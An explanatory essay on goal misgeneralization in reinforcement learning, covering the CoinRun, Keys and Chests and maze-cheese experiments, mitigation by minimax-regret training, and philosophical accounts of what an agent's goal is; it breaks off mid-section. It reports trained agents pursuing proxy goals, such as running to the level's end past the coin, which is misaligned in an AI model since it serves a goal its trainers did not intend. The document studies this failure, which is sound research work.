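# When reliance on a correlated feature amounts to pursuing a proxy goal

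## The coin, the wall and three readings of one behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually a neural network, by reward. The program acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does. When training ends and the weights no longer change, the policy is frozen and cannot learn from new outcomes.

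During training, several features of an environment often accompany the reward, and a network can earn the same reward by following any of them. When researchers later separate the features, some networks follow the wrong one just as skilfully as before. AI safety researchers commonly say that such a network is pursuing a proxy goal, one that coincided with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Whether that description is correct depends partly on the evidence and partly on what a goal is. The best-known case involves a video game about a coin.

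### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained networks play levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin gives a reward. A program generates unlimited levels, so a network gains little by memorising a route.

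Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to separate the coin from the end of the level. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always in its usual place, and then ran it on new levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent still avoided the obstacles. It generally ignored the coin, ran into it now and then by accident, and went on to the end of the level. (A revised version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Lauro Langosco as first author, and later work usually cites it under that name.)

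Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment at the company Aligned AI and measured how often the agent got the coin. Their agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50 per cent, so more than half of the coins lie in the path of anything that keeps moving right. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent's extra 3.63 points come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also trained an agent with their own proprietary method. This agent turned back for coins it had passed, and it reached 71.70 per cent. The ordinary agent's gain over the random program was less than a quarter as large as this agent's gain. These rates differ a good deal from those that Koch and colleagues plotted.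 The two sets are not comparable, because the earlier paper used a different baseline, as one of its authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result at DeepMind with another training algorithm, ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes. As a control, they also made the coin invisible. The agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been collecting coins only by bumping into them.

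A policy relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the policy's behaviour. The agent's behaviour when the coin is invisible is therefore good evidence that it does not rely on seeing the coin, but weaker evidence about what it does rely on. The end wall is the obvious candidate, but *Network Randomization* (2019) describes a CoinRun agent as seeing only its surroundings, with itself at the centre of the picture. The wall is presumably out of view for much of a level, and something else must keep the agent moving right during that time.

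In their revised paper, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was trying to reach it. An agent with that goal should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right.

The same experiment also showed a mismatch between the two networks that the training method produces, which share a lower part. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, which guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept the agent walking. Koch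 and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Since only the actor moves the character, the critic's high estimate at the wall is not in itself evidence that the agent's behaviour is aimed at the wall.

### Coin-seeker, wall-seeker or rule-follower

In training the agent runs right, clears the obstacles and finishes beside the wall with the coin. At least three accounts fit that record.

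Perhaps the agent seeks the coin and uses the wall as a sign of where the coin is. The wall is then a cue, a feature that guides behaviour because it carries information about something else. Getting the coin is the agent's terminal goal, an outcome it seeks for its own sake. Reaching the wall is an instrumental goal, an outcome it seeks because it leads to something else it seeks. On this reading, when the coin is moved, the agent still seeks what its trainers rewarded but is mistaken about where it is.

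Another reading is that the agent's terminal goal is to reach the wall, and that it has no interest in the coin, in training or afterwards. This reading fits the phrase "proxy goal" exactly, because the wall and the coin were in the same place in training but not in the test. Such an agent need not have any false beliefs.

The agent may instead be following a rule, such as "move right and jump over obstacles", without pursuing any goal. It would then end up at the wall only because following the rule takes it there.

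A second task from the same paper, Keys and Chests, shows why the difference between terminal and instrumental goals matters here. Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. They reversed the ratio for the test, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. Keys are valuable in this game only for opening chests, but the agent behaved as if it had come to value them for themselves, or as if it followed a rule of picking up any key it could reach.

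The tests with the coin and the wall count against some accounts of the CoinRun agent more than others. The agent walked through the permeable wall, which is evidence that it was not seeking the wall itself, but an agent that seeks to be as far right as possible would have done the same. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in plain view behind the agent. The coin-seeking account can explain this only by assuming that the agent could not recognise a coin by its appearance. That assumption is more plausible than it sounds, because in training the agent never needed to know what a coin looked like and only had to go to the correct place.

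Persistence is also weaker evidence here than it would be in a person. If someone stood for ten minutes at an empty spot with the coin two steps behind him, we would be convinced that he was not after the coin. But the network that Koch and colleagues trained had no memory and received one frame at a time, so it could not detect that it had arrived and found nothing. Lack of memory does not fully explain the behaviour, since the network that Shah and colleagues used had a memory component and also ran past the coin. However, its training had not included levels with an empty end either.

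The rule-following account is consistent with all of these results, including those with the permeable wall. But the rule has to contain all of the agent's skill at handling pits and monsters on levels it has never seen. As the rule covers more situations and brings the agent to the right-hand end more reliably from each, it becomes harder to say how following the rule differs from seeking the right-hand end.

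### Why reliance does not settle the matter

Suppose that someone did show that a policy relies on the wall: move the wall, and the agent goes somewhere else. A little notation makes clear why this would fit all three accounts. Write o for what the agent observes, a for an action and x for a place in the level. A wall-seeker picks the action that maximises

P(reach the wall | o, a).

A coin-seeker picks the action that maximises its chance of reaching the coin, which is, summing over places,

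Σ P(coin is at x | o) · P(reach x | o, a).

If training has left the coin-seeker with a fixed belief that the coin is beside the wall, the first factor is 1 for that place and 0 for every other. The sum then reduces to the chance of reaching the wall, which is what the wall-seeker maximises. The two agents therefore choose the same action on every observation, including observations that never occurred in training. A list of the action they choose for each observation is a rule, and a system that only looked up actions in that list would behave the same way. If the wall were moved, all three would change course in the same way.

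An intervention, which sets a variable from outside to see what changes in response, therefore shows that the wall guides the behaviour, but not what goal the behaviour serves. Separating the coin-seeker from the wall-seeker requires changing the agent's belief without changing its goal, for example by letting it learn that coins no longer lie beside walls. A frozen policy with no memory cannot learn this.

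Koch and colleagues compare the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The same behaviour can be optimal under two quite different reward functions, and the observer cannot tell them apart without finding a situation in which their optimal actions differ. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "get to the end" only if we assume that the agent can tell where the coin is. If the observer is as uncertain about the agent's beliefs as about its goals, the behaviour is again consistent with either goal.

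### What researchers have said about the agent

The literature contains all three descriptions, sometimes within one paper. Koch and colleagues write that the agent learned the proxy of reaching the far right end of the level. Elsewhere they classify the same result as an "action space proxy", in which "move right" replaces the true reward, and their permeable-wall result supports this narrower description. In the introduction to their revised version, they also allow that the agent might not recognize the coin. This concerns perception, and an agent may still be seeking something it fails to recognize.

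*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) states more definitely that the agent "in fact learns 'go to the end of the level'" instead of the goal of collecting the coin. It also explains goal misgeneralization in general as a mismatch between the goal used in training and the AI's internal representation of its goal. The paper's account of the agent is an interpretation of the original findings, because the CoinRun experiments did not look for such a representation in the actor and the paper reports no new experiment on the agent.

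Their account is also more demanding than the definition in the paper they cite for it. Shah and colleagues build their definition of goal misgeneralization in steps. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a small amount of further tuning would make it perform the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing the corresponding task well, with no further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

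- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues add that the model need not have "an internal representation of a goal, or a 'desire' to pursue it".

The CoinRun agent plausibly meets these conditions. It reaches the end of the level and misses the coin, and some evidence suggests that it could have quickly learned to collect the coin. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained with a coin-based reward needed only 100,000 further time steps, compared with 200 million in ordinary training. But the coin-seeker with a false belief and the rule-follower also meet the conditions, since one can view the behaviour of each as going to the end of the level. The definition therefore describes a kind of failure without specifying its cause.

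Another example that Shah and colleagues discuss shows how broad the definition is. An image classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies, but every training picture of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier ended up answering "wolf" whenever there was snow. They suggest that this can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Most people would more naturally say that the classifier uses snow as a sign of wolves. Both descriptions satisfy the definition, so calling something goal misgeneralization in this sense does not establish that the system has a proxy goal rather than a misleading cue.

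Koch and colleagues define the failure by behaviour too. In their first version, a system has a "behavioral objective" if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. In the revised version, they formalise this by comparing whether a model of an agent or of a mere device better explains the behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they formalise goal-directedness but do not define how low the reward must be for a failure to count.

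In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the stricter notion of planning towards internally represented goals. A policy does this if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A wall-seeker that worked this way would qualify, but the rule-follower would not. They regard it as an open question how far existing "model-free" policies, such as the CoinRun agent, plan in this sense, since these policies train without an explicit model of their environment.

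### How rare the telling cases must be

In the original experiment, the coin stayed in the same place throughout training, so nothing in the reward favoured the coin over the wall. The effect might depend on this perfect correlation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a small share of levels separates the two.

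*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a proxy goal as a reward function that makes nearly the same behaviour optimal as the true goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour optimal in some new ones. This definition relates two reward functions and an environment, and by itself implies nothing about any agent. The paper claims only that the trained policy behaves "as if" it were pursuing the proxy goal. It also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from shortcut learning by the former's emphasis on shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies, which is close to the difference between a wall-seeker and a rule-follower.

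A level is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does badly by the true goal there, and α is the share of such levels in training. Standard training aims for the highest average reward and in practice gets within some margin ε of it. If rewards are scaled so that each level yields between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. When α is no greater than ε, that policy is good enough that training may stop there. Whether training actually finds it depends on the network and the algorithm.

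Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied α from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent of levels in three small grid worlds. In the first, a variant of an experiment by Koch and colleagues, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. Standard training produced proxy-directed behaviour in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. With the dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels prevents the failure there.

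Koch and colleagues conjectured that networks favour positions over visible objects because "go to the corner" is simple in terms of actions. The dish result agrees with this, but the Keys and Chests result fits less well, because keys are visible objects and the threshold there was as high as for the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to prevent the failure by having an adversary choose training levels on which the policy has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best reward anyone could get on a level and the reward the policy gets. A policy that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will add more and more of these levels to training. They prove that a policy which nearly minimises the worst-case regret must do nearly as well as possible by the true goal in deployment. In the corner maze, all of their regret-based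 methods avoided the failure when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination worked at every non-zero share they tried, in all three worlds, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward, which is seldom available in practice. With a realistic estimate of that reward, the same method did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

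These findings make the coin-seeking account somewhat harder to extend to the mazes. A mouse trained with 1 per cent of distinguishing levels has repeatedly found the cheese away from the corner. If it sought the cheese and used the corner as a sign, it should probably have learned that the sign sometimes fails. But those levels contribute so little of the total reward that training might never have corrected its belief that the cheese is always in the corner. The behaviour also changes gradually. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, networks trained with more distinguishing levels reached it in more positions. The intermediate networks reached it in some positions but not others, so neither "it seeks the cheese" nor "it seeks the corner" describes them well.

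More systematic behaviour does not necessarily favour talk of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some on one target and others on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never met, and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object, fitted for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although an earlier maze agent that Koch and colleagues trained on yellow gems had preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Preferences for features of the first target also survived training on the second. These choices are more orderly than one would expect from a loose collection of reflexes, and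 "the agent prefers crosses" is a good summary of what many of these agents do. But a rule of heading for whatever looks most like a cross would produce the same scores.

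## The predictive view: a goal is what best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them, regardless of how the system works inside. On this view, a maze agent really prefers crosses if assuming that it does gives plenty of reliable predictions about which objects it will head for.

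### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains the idea with a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would start from the machine's exact physical state and apply the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too much labour. From the design stance, the opponent would ignore the hardware, assume that the machine functions as designed, and follow the steps of its program. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own programmers to do this. The opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, working out the best move, and expecting the computer to make it.

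*True Believers* turns this into a procedure. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will further those desires in the light of those beliefs. By default, the observer assumes that the system believes every relevant truth its experience has made available. False beliefs and bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation of how the system came to have them. Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He defends the view at greater length in his book *The Intentional Stance*.

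The same procedure applies to people, animals and machines. Dennett uses it on mammals, fish, clams and chess computers, more modestly on thermostats, and even on lightning, which "wants" the best way to ground. This helps considerably with trained networks, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. The design stance is therefore hard to apply, but the intentional stance requires only a record of what the network did. The view also fits safety researchers' practical concern with what a system will do next. "It goes to the right-hand end" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour on the altered levels much better than "it gets the coin" did, and anyone could check this without examining the network's internals.

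Anyone who has a frozen network's weights can run a copy on the same input and see what it does, which is hardly ever possible with people. Apart from any randomness in how the network picks its actions, the copy is a perfect predictor, and using it requires no mention of goals. If a goal were simply whatever predicts behaviour most accurately, running a copy would predict better than attributing any goal. So "best predicts" has to mean most accurate for a given length of description or amount of effort. This is close to Dennett's view, since he recommends the intentional stance where predicting from the physical or design stance is impractical. But an observer then needs some way to weigh accuracy against simplicity.

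### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to do this with Bayes' rule, which turns prior probabilities and evidence into updated probabilities. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of hypotheses. A device maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent, and it takes the best available action except for errors at some rate ε. Let M(device) be the probability that the device hypotheses, averaged by their prior weights, give to the recorded outputs, and let M(agent) be the same for the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts with even odds, then

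P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and give the same predictions. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a more relevant case. Used alone, it reacts to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards an entirely reactive system. If so, the CoinRun agent's lack of memory does not prevent it from having a goal. This view is more permissive than that of Ngo and colleagues, who require planning towards internally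 represented outcomes.

In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a marker moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons, each of which was a candidate goal. The device hypotheses were tables that determined the next move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. When the marker went straight to a balloon, its path was roughly 900 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family. The method still classified the path as an agent's when the marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified running in circles and turning at every wall as a device's behaviour. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts the wall-turning path better than a desire to avoid walls does, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the path in terms of that desire.

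In one path, the marker set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The device family scored 64.5, an agent family whose members could change goals scored 30.3, and an agent family whose members had to keep a single goal scored 92.1. Whether the path counts as an agent's or a device's therefore depends on whether the observer's hypotheses include agents that can change goals.

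Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's prior. If the prior penalises hypotheses only for length, any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a program of fixed length that computes the agent's best action. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But it doesn't penalise agent hypotheses for the time spent planning, so almost everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. That may be sensible, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

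### A definition of goal misgeneralization

The revised version of the CoinRun paper builds its formal definition on this comparison. According to Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy shows goal misgeneralization in a new environment if it earns little reward there and if, on average, the agent hypotheses give its paths a higher probability than the device hypotheses do. Bayes' rule then also ranks the goals that the policy might be pursuing. For a reward function R and an observed path τ,

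P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R).

"It pursues the wrong goal" thus gets an exact meaning that does not depend on anything inside the network.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. The two middle columns give negative logarithms, as before.

| Path | Agent hypotheses | Device hypotheses | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
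| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, until the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula correctly separates competent pursuit of the wrong place from incompetence. But a script generated these paths, so the test does not show that any trained network has a goal. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because each candidate goal was a square on the grid, while a device's only input was the kind of cell it was facing. Devices had no information about their position, so the comparison excluded a table of moves for each position. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They did not carry it out for the CoinRun agent.

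On an ordinary level, "reach the wall" and "move right and jump over obstacles" prescribe the same actions. Both hypotheses would therefore give the recorded actions the same probability, and the odds between them would stay at their prior value, as with the thermostat. On another level, the only way to the wall might lead left for a while, around a dead end. If the agent took that detour, the rule would need an extra clause about dead ends, which would make it longer, whereas "reach the wall" already covers the case. Enough levels of this kind would favour the goal.

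The permeable wall is evidence against "reach the wall" but leaves "get as far right as possible" and "keep moving right" about equally plausible. Calling the rule itself a goal doesn't settle the matter. The reward functions of Langosco and colleagues may depend on actions as well as places, so one can easily write a reward for every step to the right, but one can also write such a reward for any other rule. If rewards for actions are allowed, every rule-follower has the goal of following its rule, and comparing agents with devices serves no purpose.

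### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two families with a graded score. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a policy by assuming that it seeks a given outcome than by assuming that it acts at random.

The calculation starts from a utility function U and a causal model of the environment, which specifies how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Some policies achieve a low expected utility and others a high one. For every achievable level, the observer finds the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, so this is the maximum entropy policy for that level. It builds in no assumption about the system beyond how well it does by U. For a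 single decision d in a situation s, these policies all have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

β measures how consistently the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. When β is negative, it favours worse actions. Because the family covers every degree of skill, a system with little skill can still score above zero.

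The observer then checks how well each member of the family predicts the actual policy π, subtracts the score that uniform guessing would get, and keeps the best result:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | s) − log (1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions D, n_D is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over the situations and actions that occur under π. The lowest possible score is zero, which a uniformly random policy gets. The highest is the sum of log n_D, for a policy that always takes the uniquely best action. MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling or shifting U does not change the score and that a policy scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 for getting the cheese. If it always moved towards the cheese,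 it would score log 2, or 0.69.

If U is unknown, the observer can also maximise over a class of utility functions, such as all those a small neural network can express. The search may miss the best one, so the result is a lower bound on the maximum over that class.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it a square upwards. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and the back column. They scored an optimal policy for each version. Measured against the reward each policy was optimal for, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain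 the overall drop by saying that more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4.

In this second set of scores, the goal for which the researchers constructed a policy is usually not the one that best predicts it. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its movements better than the actual reward does. The other experiment, which used policies that were optimal except for a share ε of random moves, had a similar result. At ε = 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the utility function that the network found. At ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1. One likely reason for the gap is that maximum entropy policies make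 a mistake less often the more reward it loses, while these policies moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

The policies in the first experiment seem to have the narrower goal only because the agent seldom gets near the farther squares. An optimal policy specifies what to do everywhere on the grid, and an agent placed next to one of those squares would step onto it. This undermines the defence that the policies really do have the narrower goal. A better defence of the predictive view is that a neural network can express very intricate utility functions and that an observer should penalise such functions for their intricacy. MacDermott and colleagues mention this penalty as an option, but they rely instead on limiting the variables over which they define utility. They define it over places rather than moves because any policy that always does the same thing in the same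 situation gets the maximum score for a suitable goal about its own actions.

### A fork in the maze

A small calculation of a kind that does not appear in the paper shows how MEG treats a proxy. A mouse stands at a fork. One branch leads to the corner of the maze and the other to the cheese, and the mouse takes the corner branch 80 per cent of the time. Let reaching the corner have utility 1 and anything else 0. The best-fitting member of the family has β = ln 4, which reproduces the 80 and 20 per cent exactly. The score for "corner" is therefore

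0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For "cheese", the best fit is β = −ln 4. That policy makes the same predictions, and the score is again 0.19. In general, MEG gives avoiding an outcome the same score as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out themselves and justify it on the ground that doing consistently badly is no more likely to be an accident than doing consistently well. They also offer a variant that makes the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. With that variant the mouse scores +0.19 for the corner and −0.19 for the cheese.

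The sign does not show whether the mouse wants the corner or dislikes cheese, because either would produce the same behaviour at this fork. Adding a third, empty branch would help, because a mouse that merely disliked cheese would take it as often as the corner branch. If the mouse instead takes the corner branch 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, "corner" scores 0.46 and "cheese", treated as something to avoid, scores only 0.15.

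In training, the cheese was always in the corner. Suppose one branch leads to both and the other to nothing. Then the "corner" and "cheese" utility functions agree on every outcome that can occur, so they generate the same family of policies. Every policy gets the same score for both, and more training data can't distinguish the two goals. For example, a mouse that never takes the wrong branch scores 0.69 for each.

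Now let the cheese lie down the other branch in a share α of the mazes, while the mouse still always goes to the corner. "Corner" keeps its 0.69. The score for "cheese" is

(1 − α) ln (1 − α) + α ln α + ln 2,

which is 0.64 when α is 1 per cent, 0.37 when it is 10 per cent and zero when it is 50 per cent. The mouse does the same thing throughout, and only the mix of mazes changes. An observer who asks how strongly a policy pursues the cheese therefore has to specify the range of situations, and if that range is close to training, a proxy and the intended goal will have nearly the same score.

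MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about instrumental goals. If an agent influences an outcome T only through an intermediate state S, so that its decisions give no further information about T once S is known, then the highest score for any utility function over S is at least as high as the highest for any over T. They call S a pseudo-terminal goal. In CoinRun's training levels, whether the agent got the coin depended only on whether it reached the end of the level, so even an agent that cared only about the coin would have scored at least as high for reaching the end. This guarantee disappears when coins are placed randomly, because the agent can then do either one without the other.

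### Where a cue fits in

A cue matters to an agent because of what the agent believes it indicates, but MEG doesn't account for those beliefs because it computes E[U | d, s] from the true causal model. For example, suppose an agent cares only about the coin and is convinced that the coin is beside the wall. On levels where the coin is equally likely to be down either of two branches, one of which ends at the wall, this agent always goes to the wall. It scores 0.69 for "wall" and zero for "coin", so an observer who relied on the score would wrongly conclude that the agent wants the wall and doesn't care about the coin.

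Dennett's own procedure does not have this gap, because the observer works out beliefs before predicting anything. The result is mixed for the CoinRun agent. In training, the coin always lay beside the wall, which is the kind of explanation that attributing a false belief requires. But the default rule is to credit the agent with knowing about a coin in plain view, unless it cannot recognise one. It is also unclear what a game-playing network ought to desire. For people, Dennett starts from survival, comfort, food and the like. For a network, the obvious candidate is whatever its trainers rewarded, but assuming this would rule out proxy goals from the start.

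Fitting beliefs along with goals may not be enough to identify an agent's goal. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues allows for fitting both, since an agent's model of its environment may be uncertain or imperfect and may improve with experience, although in their experiments they computed the best moves from the actual grid. Each hypothesis would then pair a goal with a belief, such as "wants the wall and knows where it is" or "wants the coin and is certain that it lies beside the wall". These two pairs predict the same action for every observation, so no observation changes the odds between them. Suppose that the false belief takes ten extra bits to describe and that each bit halves the prior probability. The wall hypothesis then starts ahead by 1,024 to 1, and the odds are the same after a million observations. An observer who gave more weight to the fact that the trainers rewarded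 the coin could start with the opposite odds and would have just as little reason to revise them. A difference in beliefs can offset a difference in goals in this way well beyond CoinRun.

Defenders of the predictive view can accept that the two descriptions predict equally well. They may say that if both give the same predictions about everything a frozen policy will ever do, there is no real difference between them, and we can use whichever is more convenient. This is consistent, but it means giving up the distinction between a cue and a goal for such policies and keeping it only for systems that can still learn.

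Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require naming a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it. They trained classifiers to estimate the ratio of these two probabilities in small artificial environments. They then tried a related test on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, where a classifier could detect from a model's activations whether fine-tuning had used a few words of each text or all of them. That distinction is very different from whether a model has goals. Even if the estimate were reliable, it would not distinguish seeking the wall from seeking the coin, since each is optimal for some reward function.

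A more promising reply is to require that a goal predict behaviour well across many kinds of situation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may predict behaviour well when circumstances change, while spurious ones do so only on a particular distribution. They leave computing MEG under interventions to future work. The permeable wall was a test of this kind, and "reach the wall" failed it. But testing more kinds of situation cannot distinguish the wall-seeker from the coin-seeker with a fixed false belief.

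The reply also changes the view, because a goal becomes what best predicts how a system's behaviour would change if conditions did, rather than what best predicts the behaviour it actually shows. *Discovering Agents* uses this kind of adaptation to distinguish agents from other systems. For example, a rock in a pipe may happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

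## The dispositional view: a goal is what the system would change its behaviour to bring about

A disposition is a fact about what something would do under stated conditions, whether or not they ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains desire as a disposition in *Inquiry* (1984), and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies his account to artificial systems. According to Stalnaker, someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it in a world where all their beliefs were true. Likewise, someone believes something if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where it and their other beliefs were true.

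The condition about true beliefs allows for mistakes. A coin-seeker that believes the coin is beside the wall will run past a coin in the middle of the level, but it would have got the coin if its belief had been true. The definitions also don't require the agent to have any particular inner workings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs on this account if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

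But the account attributes too many desires. Suppose a wall-seeker also believes that coins lie beside walls, but has no interest in coins. In any world where that belief is true, its behaviour gets it the coin, so it counts as desiring the coin. An agent would likewise count as desiring every other side effect it correctly expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics make a similar complaint about a simpler theory, on which to desire something is just to be disposed to act to bring it about. They say that theory isn't restrictive enough.

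*On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes Graham Oddie's objection to Stalnaker. In Oddie's example, a demon plants a chip in a man's brain, and from then on he turns on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He is disposed to bring it about that radios are on, but it seems odd to say he wants them on.

One way to tighten the account is to ask which outcomes an agent would change its behaviour to bring about. A wall-seeker would keep to its old route even if it learned the coin had moved, so the coin is not its goal. But the man with the radios still passes this test, because he would flip a switch the other way if he learned it worked backwards. Anyone who still denies that he wants the radio on must think desire requires more than a disposition, perhaps seeing something good in the radio being on. That extra condition may not matter much to someone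 worried about what a machine will do.

### Where the wall is and being at the wall

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work out this idea in detail in *Agent Incentives*, using causal influence diagrams to map decision problems. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other variables, with arrows showing what influences what. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

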